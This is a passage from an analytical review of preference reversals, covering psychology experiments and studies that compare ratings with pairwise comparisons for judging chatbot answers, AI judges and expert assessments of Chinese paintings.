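where v is the value in millions of dollars that she puts on saving a life. X saves 100 lives and Y saves 30. If v is .7 when she chooses, X scores 70 − 55 = 15 and Y scores 21 − 12 = 9, so she picks X. If v is .5 when she fills in the missing cost, the cost of X that makes the scores equal is 12 + .5 × 70 = $47 million. At the real cost of $55 million, X then scores −5 and Y scores 3. The order changes when v passes 43/70, or about .61.

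Tversky and colleagues call this the prominence effect. The more important attribute (here, lives) counts for more when people choose than when they match. People who are choosing can pick the option that is better on the most important attribute, which gives them a good reason for their decision. Matching requires them to fill in a missing number, so they have to trade one attribute off against the other.

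The prices of gambles illustrate another principle, compatibility, by which an attribute counts for more when the answer is in the same units. The amount to win and the price are both in dollars, so the amount should count for more when people price a gamble. Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, found fewer reversals when people stated the value of a gamble as a probability instead of a sum of money, as the principle predicts. As their title indicates, they think randomness in people's choices is also part of the explanation.

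Preference learning mostly uses ratings and choices, which may differ less than prices and choices do. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that people favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more often when they chose between options or said how strongly they preferred one than when they matched options or gave them a monetary value. Ratings fell in between. This suggests that a comparison scale from "A much better" to "B much better" works more like a choice than like two separate ratings.

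Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) dispute that the weights change. They argue that a gamble's probabilities and payoffs keep the same subjective values in every format, but that people combine them by different rules, roughly adding them to rate a gamble and multiplying them to price it. If this is right, an analyst who knew both rules could recover the same subjective values from either kind of answer, but would still have to decide which rule to use to rank the gambles.

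### Judging options alone or side by side

Choosing between two gambles differs from pricing one gamble in both the kind of answer a person gives and the number of options she sees. The traffic problem shows that the kind of answer can matter by itself, since people see both programmes in either task. Christopher Hsee kept the kind of answer the same and changed only whether people judged the options together or separately.

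In an experiment from Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, students imagined hiring a programmer to work in a fictional computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, and the other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. Some students saw both candidates and others saw only one, but all of them named a salary. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average offers:

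| | 70 programs, grade 3.0 | 10 programs, grade 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Both candidates seen | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| One candidate seen | $26,800 | $32,700 |

Hsee's explanation is that students know what a good grade is but can't tell whether 70 programs is a lot, so they judge a single candidate by the grade. When they see both candidates, they notice that one has seven times the experience. The preference for experience in the joint condition was not statistically clear by itself, but the change between the conditions was.

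An experiment with CD players shows that missing information can cause such a reversal. One player held 5 discs and had a distortion of .003 percent, and the other held 20 and had a distortion of .01 percent. Everyone knew that lower distortion meant better sound, but only some learned that distortion in most players ranges from .002 to .012 percent.

| | 5 discs, better sound | 20 discs, worse sound |
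|---|---|---|
| Range unknown, both seen | $228 | $204 |
| Range unknown, one seen | $212 | $256 |
| Range known, both seen | $222 | $186 |
| Range known, one seen | $222 | $177 |

Once people knew the range, they preferred the player with better sound in both conditions. Knowing the range also changed how students rated an applicant's potential from 0 to 10 after seeing her score on an invented test. Without further information, a score of 1,100 earned an average rating of 5.1 and a score of 1,400 earned 5.8. When students knew that these were the worst and best possible scores, the ratings were 3.0 and 8.3. Ratings of single items can therefore leave out an attribute that people care about when they don't know what counts as a good value for it.

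People who judge items alone can even rate the plainly worse one higher. Hsee (1998) found that they rated a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware above a set with the same 24 pieces plus seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. Weaver and Garcia, in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, suggest that a similar pattern arises because people average the parts of a single item but add them up when comparing two. Adding a mildly impressive job to an excellent CV would then make the CV look worse on its own but better next to another CV.

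The closest parallel to ratings and pairwise comparisons is a 1992 study by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White, which changed both the kind of answer and the number of options people saw at once. Participants imagined settling a dispute with a neighbour. When they compared two settlements directly, 75 percent found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour more acceptable than $500 each. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71 percent rated the equal split higher.

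Seeing the options together may also explain part of the original effect with gambles. Schmeltzer, Caverni and Warglien (2004), in *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?*, had people either choose or price gambles, which they saw together or apart. People preferred the riskier gambles when they saw them apart and the safer ones when they saw them together, whether choosing or pricing.

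In practice, the two conditions are the ends of a continuum. Someone who rates hundreds of items can compare new ones with those she remembers, so her later ratings may be closer to side-by-side judgments than her first ratings are.

### Why subtraction does not help

As the first section showed, subtraction can remove a rater's leniency but not a change in weights. In the traffic example, the person gave lives a weight of .7 when choosing and .5 when matching.

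Averaging the two weights gives .6, which puts Y ahead by one point. But if choices count three times as much as matches, the average is .65 and X wins. The data contain no neutral value of v, so the analyst has to assume how much to trust each format.

A high correlation between formats does not rule out this problem. Suppose options have two unrelated attributes that vary equally. One format weights them .8 and .6, and the other weights them .6 and .8. The scores in the two formats correlate at .8 × .6 + .6 × .8 = .96, which would look excellent in a multitrait-multimethod matrix. But if the attributes are normally distributed, the formats still put about 9 percent of randomly chosen pairs in opposite orders, even without random error. In these pairs, each option is better on one attribute and the advantages nearly balance.

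Lichtenstein and Slovic deliberately paired bets that had nearly equal average payoffs but very different chances of winning. Reversal rates would probably be much lower for bets picked at random. For the same reason, a developer who asks people to compare two chatbot answers of similar quality but different strengths should expect more disagreement between answer formats than the overall correlation suggests.

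Some additional assumptions are easier to defend than others. Most people would probably trust the judgments about the CD players made by people who knew the range, and these agreed whether people saw one player or two. There is no such reason to prefer one answer about the traffic programmes, because everyone had the same information in both tasks.

### Constructed and discovered preferences

Slovic and many other psychologists have concluded that people often construct their preferences when someone asks for them. On this view, a person who has never thought about the value of a gamble works it out from whatever the question makes easy to use, such as the amount she could win. She may have no earlier preference for a better format to measure. The student who priced his bets three times and reversed each time fits this view, as do the two people who stood by their answers after a long interview.

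In 1996, Plott proposed that people have consistent preferences but need practice, incentives and feedback to find out what they are. He called this the discovered preference hypothesis. If he is right, reversals are mistakes people make because they are inexperienced. The six people who changed an answer after a little persuasion were under pressure from an interviewer who kept pointing out their inconsistency, so their changes may not support the hypothesis.

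The main evidence for Plott's view comes from *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (Cox and Grether, 1993), in which people priced bets in repeated second-price auctions. In these auctions, another person's bid sets the price the winner pays or receives, so everyone does best by bidding what the bet is worth to them. After five rounds, people's bids generally agreed with their choices, and the usual kind of reversal was no more common than the opposite kind. This also gives some reason to trust choices more than prices, at least for gambles.

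But practice alone did not have the same effect. People who repeatedly priced bets on their own, with random offers in place of an auction, gave answers similar to the auction group's at first, but by the fifth round the two groups' answers differed. The market may have helped people discover how much they valued the bets, or they may have moved their bids towards the prices they saw other people set. In the second case, the bids would become more orderly without being better evidence of what each person wanted. Researchers could test which explanation is right by giving people misleading market prices and seeing whether their bids follow.

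Annotators who judge AI responses usually get plenty of practice but no market prices, and they rarely find out how well the responses they preferred worked for users. So even if Plott is right about markets, more practice may not be enough to make their ratings and comparisons agree.

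## Chatbot answers judged by rating and by pairwise comparison

Bansal and colleagues were the first to study ratings and comparisons in detail as feedback for language models. They had Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot, write five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. Some annotators scored answers one at a time from 1 to 7, based on accuracy, coherence, harmlessness and their own impression. Others saw two answers and picked the better one or called them equal. The researchers then turned the ratings into comparisons, so that a 5 and a 4 counted as a win for the first answer and two 5s as a tie. The two formats gave different results for 59.4 percent of 500 pairs judged by people, and for 58 percent of about 42,000 pairs judged by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model.

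### What counts as a disagreement

These figures count a tie in one format and a winner in the other as a disagreement. The full table for the human annotators gives more detail, in percent of all pairs.

| Result of the ratings | Comparison: tie | Comparison: first answer wins | Comparison: second answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| First answer wins | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
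| Second answer wins | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

Ratings and pairwise comparisons agreed on 40.6 percent of pairs. On another 45 percent, only one format produced a tie, and on 14.2 percent the formats had opposite winners. When both formats had a winner, it was the same answer about two-thirds of the time (27.3 of 41.5 percent), compared with about half by chance. Only about 207 pairs had a winner in both formats, so the true rate could easily be six points higher or lower.

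So outright contradictions are much rarer than the headline suggests, but the agreement is still poor. If the two formats had nothing to do with each other, their totals for ties and wins alone would produce agreement on

.408 × .309 + .291 × .320 + .300 × .371 = .33

or 33 percent of pairs. The observed 40.6 percent is only slightly better. For GPT-3.5 the corresponding figures are 42 percent observed and 38 percent expected, with opposite winners on 8.9 percent of pairs.

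Many of the ties depend on details of the procedure. People comparing answers were told to use the "Equally Good/Bad" option sparingly, but nothing discouraged raters from giving two answers the same score. In their analysis of agreement between annotators, Bansal and colleagues averaged three people's ratings and rounded to a whole number. If they built the main table the same way, averages of 5.33 and 4.67 both became 5, which erased a difference the raters had expressed.

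GPT-3.5 had no option to call two answers equal. The researchers asked it about each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and recorded a tie when its choice changed. This happened on 47 percent of pairs. These ties show that the order affected GPT-3.5's choice, not necessarily that it judged the two answers equally good.

### Different people in each format

The appendix reports that 26 annotators took part, 13 for each format, so apparently nobody did both. It says explicitly that the two groups did not overlap for a smaller set of judgments with written explanations. The human table therefore compares one group's ratings with another group's choices, and the groups may simply have had different tastes.

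One group's ratings agreed with the other group's comparisons about as well as annotators using the same format agreed with each other. Bansal and colleagues checked how often one annotator's choice matched the majority choice of three others in the same format. They counted half a point when only one side had a tie, and found 62.7 percent agreement. Scored the same way, the ratings and comparisons agree at 40.6 + 45/2 = 63.1 percent.

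The comparison isn't quite fair. The combined verdict of three people should vary less than one person's, so if format had no effect, two groups of three should agree more often than a group and a single person. Still, ordinary disagreement between annotators could account for much of the 60 percent.

The researchers tested how much the result depended on the annotators by repeatedly choosing three of the four judgments of each item at random. Across these selections, the disagreement had a standard deviation of only 1.6 points. But any two selections share at least two of their three judgments for each item, so the test provides little evidence about what a new group of people would do.

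### What repeated judgments would have added

Nobody judged the same item twice in the same format either, so the effect of format can't be separated from random error. Suppose each choice matches a settled preference 80 percent of the time, which fits the repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. If three people share a preference, their majority is then right 90 percent of the time. Two such majorities would pick the same answer 81 percent of the time, well above the two-thirds agreement that Bansal and colleagues found between formats. On these assumptions, the format probably matters. But if the annotators have different tastes, their majorities are less stable, and two-thirds agreement might be normal even within one format.

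Ratings need to be repeated separately because small changes in them can create or remove ties. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, when people repeated their judgments of how similar two answers were, about a quarter of the judgments moved by one point on the five-point scale and none moved by more. If quality ratings were equally stable, and the two ratings in a pair changed independently and were as likely to rise as to fall, about 40 percent of pairs with equal ratings would no longer be tied the second time. Raters can therefore be quite consistent while the winners and ties derived from their ratings change a lot.

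If the same people had judged in both formats, as experts did with paintings in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), this would also have removed the differences between groups.

The study of chatbot answers came closest to repeating its ratings in a third procedure, in which annotators saw two answers together but rated each from 1 to 7. These ratings disagreed with the earlier ones on 58 percent of 500 pairs, almost as often as choices did. Seeing the answers side by side may have changed the annotators' criteria, as it did for Hsee's students who imagined hiring programmers. Or any second round of judgments might have disagreed with the first about that often.

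Bansal and colleagues also found that the answers in conflicting pairs were closer in quality. When both formats had a winner, the average gap between the human ratings was 1.58 points if the winners matched and 1.28 if they didn't. They suggest that people pay attention to different qualities when two answers are close. Random error would produce the same pattern, since it reverses small differences more easily than large ones.

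Differences in how annotators weighted length probably don't explain the gap between ratings and pairwise comparisons. In people's comparisons, preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, and longer answers did not get consistently higher ratings. Annotators may still have weighted other attributes differently in the two formats.

### Reward models that inherit a format

The researchers next tested whether the format of a reward model's training data affects which answers it selects. They had too few human judgments for training, so they used judgments from GPT-3.5. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings with the squared-error loss, and another on its comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. Alpaca then wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest. This is a simple way to improve a chatbot's output without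 retraining it.

People then judged the selected answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, with a tie counting as half a win. When they judged by comparison, randomly chosen Alpaca answers won 33.9 percent of the time. Answers selected using rating data won 39.2 percent of the time, and those selected using comparison data won 45.1 percent. The table gives the gains over random Alpaca answers in percentage points.

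| How people judged the answers | Selected with rating data | Selected with comparison data |
|---|---|---|
| By comparison | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| By rating | 5.0 | 4.3 |

A developer who tested only by comparison would conclude that comparison data worked about twice as well, while one who tested only by rating would see no real difference. The 0.7-point lead for rating data in the bottom row is well within sampling error, so the human results do not show that each kind of data does better when tested in its own format. They do suggest that most or all of comparison data's advantage depends on how people judge the results.

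A reward model can learn the effects of the answer format because it learns whatever helps predict annotators' judgments. If annotators give more weight to confident wording when they compare answers than when they rate them, a model trained on comparisons will select confidently worded answers. Annotators who also evaluate by comparison will tend to favour those answers for the same reason. The answers will then appear to have improved, even if users gain nothing from the wording.

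Another possible explanation is that comparison data is better in a way that ratings are too coarse to detect. Ratings produce many ties, and counting each tie as half a win pulls every win rate towards 50 percent. But coarse ratings should also have reduced the gain from rating data, and that gain barely changed.

In further experiments in the appendix, with GPT-3.5 as the judge, the better-performing type of training data changed with the evaluation format. The researchers repeated the selection with reward models built on a different language model, RoBERTa-Large. Under rating, answers selected with rating data won 47.7 percent of the time, and answers selected with comparison data won 42.0 percent. Under comparison, the figures were 43.9 and 47.3 percent. The pattern persisted when the researchers turned the ratings into pairs and trained both reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss,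 so the choice of loss doesn't explain it. When they retrained Alpaca on the selected answers instead, the differences shrank to about one point in each direction.

These reversals are less surprising given that GPT-3.5 both supplied the training data and judged the results. A reward model trained on its ratings could simply have learned GPT-3.5's rating habits. The human evaluation avoids this problem, but its reversal is too small to trust. To find out whether a reward model has learned a format effect, a developer should test it in a format other than the one that supplied its training data, or against an outside measure of quality.

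### Confident wording and AI judges

Language models now do much of the judging, to label training data and to score benchmarks. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether irrelevant features of an answer affect these judgments more in one format than in the other. They used four open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family.

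In the first experiment, each prompt combined a question with three formatting instructions that a computer can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. A language model wrote answers that followed all three instructions, then rewrote them to sound more assertive, long-winded or flattering. The judges had to consider only whether an answer followed the instructions, so the original and the rewritten version deserved a tie. The judges gave both versions the same score 85 to 93 percent of the time when rating, but called them equal only 2 to 7 percent of the time when comparing.

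This alone doesn't show that rating is better, because a seven-point scale can hide a small effect of style. A second test therefore paired an answer that followed every instruction with one that broke some of them. Accuracy was high in both formats, especially when the worse answer broke two or three instructions. After the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, accuracy dropped sharply for comparisons, particularly when that answer broke only one or two instructions, but hardly changed for ratings. The ratings therefore reflected real differences in quality and were largely unaffected by the assertive tone.

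This contrasts with the human choices between traffic programmes in the previous section, where choosing gave more weight to the more important attribute.

The paper's best-known figures come from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. Tripathi and colleagues recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, rewrote the losing answer in one of the three styles, and asked again. The preference flipped about 35 percent of the time with comparisons and 9 percent with ratings. These flips are less clearly mistakes, because a politer or more expert-sounding answer to an open-ended question may really be better. In a related test, making three low-ranked chatbots' answers more assertive moved the chatbots up a leaderboard based on comparisons and had less effect on one based on ratings.

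### Fifty verdicts on the same pair

The 2023 study did not repeat its judgments. Yagubyan (2026) did so in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, though with AI judges. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared a pair of answers to each of 29 tasks 50 times, in random order, and rated each answer from 1 to 10 50 times. On average, 13.6 percent of comparisons differed from the majority verdict for that pair. The rate exceeded 20 percent for 8 of the 29 tasks with each judge, and reached 56 percent for one task.

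Yagubyan describes the average as the share of verdicts that would change on a second run, but two runs can disagree more often than that because either may depart from the majority verdict. Making text generation less random reduced the average to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini.

The average scores of the two answers to a task differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan concludes that comparisons can make weak or nonexistent differences look decisive, but there is little evidence that the differences were nonexistent. Individual scores for the same answer varied with a standard deviation of about 0.6, so averages of 50 scores should differ by about 0.1 when two answers are equally good. The observed gaps were roughly two to four times as large. Many of the pairs probably differed slightly in quality, but a single rating was too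 noisy to reveal it. Random variation between repeats made up 44.7 percent of the variance in the scores, so the ratings also had a reliability problem.

The study deliberately used answers close in quality, with averages of 9.3 and 9.4, so the verdicts would probably be steadier for ordinary pairs. It also found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the answer labelled A on 21 of the 29 tasks. This could be a bias towards the first position, but GPT-4o-mini had written those answers and may have preferred its own style.

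### The case for comparisons

In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Tripathi and colleagues. He treats chatbots as the objects of measurement in generalizability theory and asks how reliably one AI judge can rank them. The main data are nine judges' ratings, from 0 to 5, of 42 combinations of chatbot and prompt.

Asking more questions reduces some kinds of error, but not a judge's particular liking for one chatbot. With a single judge and an unlimited number of questions, reliability therefore reaches a ceiling of

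σₛ² / (σₛ² + σₛⱼ²)

where σₛ² is the variance between chatbots and σₛⱼ² the variance from judges ranking them differently. In a smaller experiment, four judges compared answers from 12 chatbots with those of a fixed opponent, in both orders. One chatbot dropped out of the final analysis. The variances were .0801 and .0011, which gives a ceiling of .986. For ratings, the nine judges produced ceilings between .60 and .79 on four sets of questions.

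The gap depends partly on the choice of judges and on the rating procedure. The nine judges included a deliberately weak model and an outdated one, and with only the six current models the ceilings for ratings rise to between .80 and .93. On MT-Bench questions, switching from a general rubric to the benchmark's own instructions, a 1 to 10 scale and some reference answers raised the ceiling from .62 to .80. A poor result with one rating scale therefore does not show that all ratings perform poorly.

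Comparisons also gave an advantage to the answer that came first, a problem that separate ratings avoid. A chatbot won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, and for one chatbot the difference was 25 points. The median improvement in 53 published comparisons was only 7 points. Running every comparison in both orders balances this advantage but doubles the number of comparisons.

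### Why the studies recommend different formats

Tripathi and colleagues recommend ratings, Anand's results favour comparisons, and Yagubyan advises reporting both. Much of the conflict arises because Anand measures whether judges agree with one another, while Tripathi and colleagues measure whether irrelevant features change the verdict. If all judges favour assertive answers when comparing, they will agree almost perfectly while making the same mistake.

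Anand makes a similar point with ratings of news summaries. Using more judges and more articles raised reliability from .71 to .96, but the rank correlation with experts' judgments rose only from .60 to .71.

The studies also differ in how close in quality the paired answers are. Anand's chatbots range from GPT-3.5 to much newer models, whereas Yagubyan chose answers of nearly equal quality. Brocai and Becker (2026) show how much this matters in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, where six small AI judges compared school texts and student essays. On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, gave the same verdict after the order was swapped on only 22 percent of pairs, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their overall rankings correlated about equally with teachers' judgments, at .68 and .69. Most flips involved texts of similar quality, where errors have little effect on a ranking.

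A judge that is unreliable on close pairs can thus be good enough for a leaderboard with large gaps between chatbots. Training a reward model requires a more reliable judge, because the answers often come from the same chatbot and are similar in quality. More data will average out random errors, but it won't remove a judge's tendency to prefer the more confidently worded answer when two answers are close.

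Coarse scales explain part of the remaining disagreement between ratings and comparisons. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) defined disagreement as Bansal and colleagues did, including ties, and used a five-point rating scale. Ratings and comparisons disagreed on 23.3 percent of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B and 28.0 percent for GPT-4o. When they used a 100-point scale and averaged the scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, disagreement fell to 14.9 and 22.6 percent. These rates are far below GPT-3.5's 58 percent, but Wang and colleagues balanced their data across quality levels, which probably made many pairs easier to judge. A small reasoning model built on Llama had a rate of 58.8 percent, so newer kinds of model are not always more consistent.

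### From AI judges to people

Findings that follow from the arithmetic of measurement, such as the ties that coarse scales create, should apply to human judges too, though the size of each effect may be quite different. On the news summaries, raters' disagreement about how the systems ranked, relative to the differences between the systems, was .07 to .13 for AI judges, .34 for human experts and .67 for crowd workers. Human ratings may therefore need more repeats or more raters than AI ratings.

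It is also unclear whether people, like the AI judges, would resist confident wording better when rating answers than when comparing them. Tripathi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that assertiveness influences people's judgments, though they did not test any people. An AI judge that rates answers in separate requests does not remember the previous ones, but a person who has just read a confident answer may find the next one hesitant even when rating them separately. A direct test would have the same people judge original and reworded answers in both formats, with some repeats in each, and use answers whose accuracy the researchers can check.

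## Paintings judged in both formats by the same experts

PPaint, the dataset introduced in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, meets part of this description, but it uses paintings instead of chatbot answers. It contains 150 Chinese paintings, with 50 each of flowers and birds, landscapes, and figures. Five specialists from fine-arts academies judged each category, 15 in total. They judged brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception (the mood a painting conveys) and overall quality.

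Each expert first rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on every dimension, which produced 3,750 ratings in all. After two days' rest, the same experts each compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs of those paintings on every dimension, with ties allowed, which produced 45,900 pairwise judgments.

Unlike in the study by Bansal and colleagues, the judges are the same in both formats, and so are the items and the dimensions. If the experts agree more in one format, it can't be because that format had a panel with more similar tastes.

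The two procedures still differed in more than the answer format. Every expert rated the paintings before comparing them, so the comparisons benefited from familiarity with them. The researchers provided reference paintings that illustrated each score, which experts could look at while rating, so that everyone would understand the scale the same way. The comparisons also took about 108 hours in total, against 7 for the ratings.

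### How much the experts agree

The researchers used each expert's judgments to rank the 50 paintings on each dimension. For ratings they used the scores directly, and for comparisons they used Elo, a method from chess that calculates scores from wins, losses and draws. They measured agreement in four ways and averaged the results over the 15 combinations of category and dimension.

| Measure | Comparisons | Ratings |
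|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the five experts' orders (Kendall's W) | .795 | .697 |
| Correlation between the orders from two halves of the panel | .836 | .757 |
| Share of good, medium and poor triplets put in the right order | .92 | .86 |
| Share of pairs that an expert orders as the whole panel does | .787 | .694 |

Kendall's W is 1 when all judges give the same order. With five judges whose orders are unrelated, it averages .2, so the values in the table look higher than they are. If r̄ is the average rank correlation between two experts, then

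r̄ = (5W − 1) / 4

which gives .74 for comparisons and .62 for ratings. W was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations, but these come from only three panels. The same five people judged all five dimensions of a painting on one screen, so the 14 results are not independent.

The gap was larger for overall quality and artistic conception than for coloration. The researchers suggest that comparing helps most when the criteria are vague.

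### Equal numbers of judgments

A ranking based on an expert's ratings uses one score per painting on each dimension. A ranking based on the expert's comparisons uses about 24 judgments per painting, because each painting appears in about 24 pairs. Random error averages out over those judgments, so comparisons could produce more agreement even if a single comparison were no better than a single rating.

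So that both formats covered the same 612 pairs, the researchers converted each expert's ratings into wins, losses and ties. All five experts agreed on 42.4 percent of pairs when comparing and 28.7 percent when rating. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was .373 for comparisons and .306 for ratings.

This check looks at single verdicts, so the comparisons no longer gain from averaging, but its result depends on ties in the ratings. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 in 81 percent of ratings, so at least about a third of that expert's pairs are ties. Another used these scores in only 10 percent. Two experts who spread their scores so differently would disagree on many pairs even if they had the same taste. The gap between the formats nearly vanishes under Kendall's τ, another measure of how similarly two experts order the paintings (.552 for comparisons and .532 for ratings). The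 usual version of τ adjusts for ties, so ties probably account for much of the gap on the other measures.

A second check varied the number of experts. One expert's order correlated with the full panel's at .860 for comparisons and .791 for ratings; with three experts, the correlations were .947 and .910. The check used the same number of experts for both formats, but each expert still made 612 comparisons and 50 ratings per dimension.

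Neither check equalises the effort. In 108 hours, the experts could have rated every painting about 15 times. If 18 percent of the variance in an expert's single ratings were random error, averaging 15 independent ratings would raise the correlation between two experts from .62 to .62 / (.82 + .18/15), or about .75, and the gap would disappear. The experts' repeated comparisons agreed 78 to 93 percent of the time. They also rated ten paintings twice, but the paper gives no result for those, so the share of random error in the ratings is unknown.

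### Agreement and what the experts value

Like the AI judges in the previous section, experts can agree because they share a bias. If vivid colours stand out when paintings are shown side by side, all five experts may favour the more vivid one, even when judging composition. Agreement within one format is therefore closer to what Campbell and Fiske call reliability than to what they call validity.

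Schools and examiners have used comparisons to mark essays, and research on that practice distinguishes agreement between judges from the validity of their judgments. *Scale Separation Reliability* finds that the usual reliability statistic for such comparisons can measure the correlation between groups of judges, but gives mixed results as a measure of the correlation with the truth. Thwaites, Jadoulle and Paquot (2025), in *Comparative judgment in L2 writing assessment*, had three groups of judges compare the same 25 essays and comment on each decision. The comments suggested that the groups' scales were not equally valid, because the judges paid attention to different things.

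The triplets are the closest thing PPaint has to an outside standard. Experts had discussed paintings and sorted them into good, medium and poor, and comparisons reproduced this sorting somewhat better than ratings did. However, the sorting was also an expert judgment and covered only overall quality, so it gives little evidence about which format better reflects the experts' views of two good paintings.

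### From comparisons to scores between 1 and 5

Comparisons put paintings in order but don't show whether the best one is excellent or merely better than the rest. Ratings show this if the experts use the scale the same way. The researchers therefore use the comparisons to rank the paintings and the ratings to estimate how good each one is.

They start by choosing anchors, which are paintings that the experts rated similarly. For each category and dimension, they look for two paintings at each of levels 2, 3 and 4, and pick those with the smallest spread of ratings. This gives three to six anchors out of 50 paintings.

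Next they calculate a hidden quality q for each painting from the comparisons. In the Elo version, every painting starts at 1500. After a comparison between paintings i and j, the score of i changes by

K(o − E), where E = σ((qᵢ − qⱼ)/τ)

Here o is 1 for a win, .5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, E is the expected result, and τ sets the scale of the scores (it is not Kendall's τ). The score of j changes by the opposite amount. K starts at 32, so a win over a painting with the same score initially adds 16 points. In pairs that include an anchor, K is 6. The calculation goes through all the pairs 150 times with gradually smaller steps. After each pass, every anchor moves 15 percent of the way towards a target based on its rating. The targets for neighbouring rating levels are 400 points apart.

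The other version uses Davidson's extension of the Bradley-Terry model, which gives ties their own probability:

P(i wins) = e^qᵢ / (e^qᵢ + e^qⱼ + ν e^((qᵢ + qⱼ)/2))

P(tie) = ν e^((qᵢ + qⱼ)/2) / (e^qᵢ + e^qⱼ + ν e^((qᵢ + qⱼ)/2))

Experts call similar paintings equal more often when ν is larger. The researchers choose the qualities and ν to make the observed results as probable as possible, while penalizing anchors that differ from their targets.

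Finally, an S-shaped curve turns each quality into a score:

score = 1 + 4σ(aq + b)

The score is 3 when aq + b is 0, about 3.9 when it is 1 and about 4.5 when it is 2. It approaches 1 and 5 without reaching them. The researchers fit a and b jointly to the anchors from all 15 combinations of category and dimension.

No expert compared a landscape with a figure painting, so comparisons between scores in different categories depend on the anchors alone. If the landscape panel is one point more lenient than the figure panel, the scores of its anchors and most of its other paintings will be about a point too high. Individual experts' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, so a difference of this size is possible. Choosing paintings on which a panel agrees does not remove leniency that its members share.

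The method also has to favour one format when the two conflict. If experts rate painting A above painting B but usually prefer B when they compare them, PPaint will generally put B first, though the anchors can reverse this. In *Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* (2026), people judged degraded versions of light fields, images that also record the direction of light. Ratings fixed the overall order, and comparisons only decided between images with the same rating, so that study's method would put A first. Both methods produce a fine-grained scale, but neither tests which order the judges would stand by.

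### Two constructions with the same anchors

The two versions give nearly identical results. "Without anchors" here means that nothing pulls the anchors towards their targets during the calculation.

| Elo version against Davidson version | With anchors | Without anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | .9951 | .9993 |
| Pairs with the same result | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Average difference in score, in points | .157 | .282 |

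The paper's claim that the two versions diverge substantially without anchors holds for the scores but not for the order, which agrees slightly better without them. The comparisons had already determined the order, and the anchors mainly aligned the two scales.

High agreement about the order is no surprise, because both versions use the same judgments and nearly the same model. When there are no ties, Elo's update is a step-by-step way of fitting the Bradley-Terry model, as Szczecinski (2026) shows in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*. Ties make less difference than one might expect. With ν = 2, Davidson's model becomes

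P(i wins) = p², P(tie) = 2p(1 − p), P(j wins) = (1 − p)²

where p = σ((qᵢ − qⱼ)/2). The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to qᵢ is then o − p, which is Elo's update with a doubled scale, as *FIFA ranking* (2022) points out for football. This value of ν implies that equal paintings tie half the time. PPaint's Davidson version estimates ν from the data instead, so the versions are close relatives but not identical.

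The two versions' agreement about the scores doesn't validate the anchors either. If every anchor in a category were one point too high, both versions would raise that category's scores and still agree with each other. The researchers also used this agreement to choose the 400-point distance between levels. With 1200 points, the average difference was .241, and the score distributions matched in 12 of the 15 combinations. With 400 points and a single curve for all of them, they matched in all 15. A better test would be to leave out some anchors and check how well the method predicts their ratings, or to ask a new panel to rate the same paintings.

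### The matrix that PPaint could fill

Judging five dimensions in two formats gives ten measures, enough for a ten-by-ten multitrait-multimethod matrix. Its 45 correlations would be computed across the 50 paintings in a category, not across the judges.

| Correlations | Number |
|---|---|
| Different dimensions, both rated | 10 |
| Different dimensions, both compared | 10 |
| Same dimension, rated and compared | 5 |
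| Different dimensions, one rated and one compared | 20 |

The paper reports none of the 45. It gives correlations between different experts' judgments on the same dimension in the same format, which could stand in for the reliabilities on the matrix's diagonal. But it doesn't report how well an expert's ratings match the same expert's comparisons, although the design is ideal for that. The researchers plan to release the individual judgments, so others could calculate that match.

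The formats may differ by more than random error, though the evidence is indirect. The researchers trained a small vision model on comparisons it had made of other paintings. Its scores correlated .709 with the fused scores, whose order comes mostly from comparisons, but only .621 with the experts' average ratings. A version trained on its own ratings showed a similar drop, from .557 to .482, so the format of the training data doesn't explain the drop. Noise in the ratings explains little of it. The reliabilities estimated from the correlations between experts are about .89 for a panel's average ratings and .93 for its comparisons. That difference would lower the model's correlation by only about 2 percent, while the observed drops are 12 and 13 percent. Part of the rest may come from the researchers selecting the best stage of training by its match with the fused scores.

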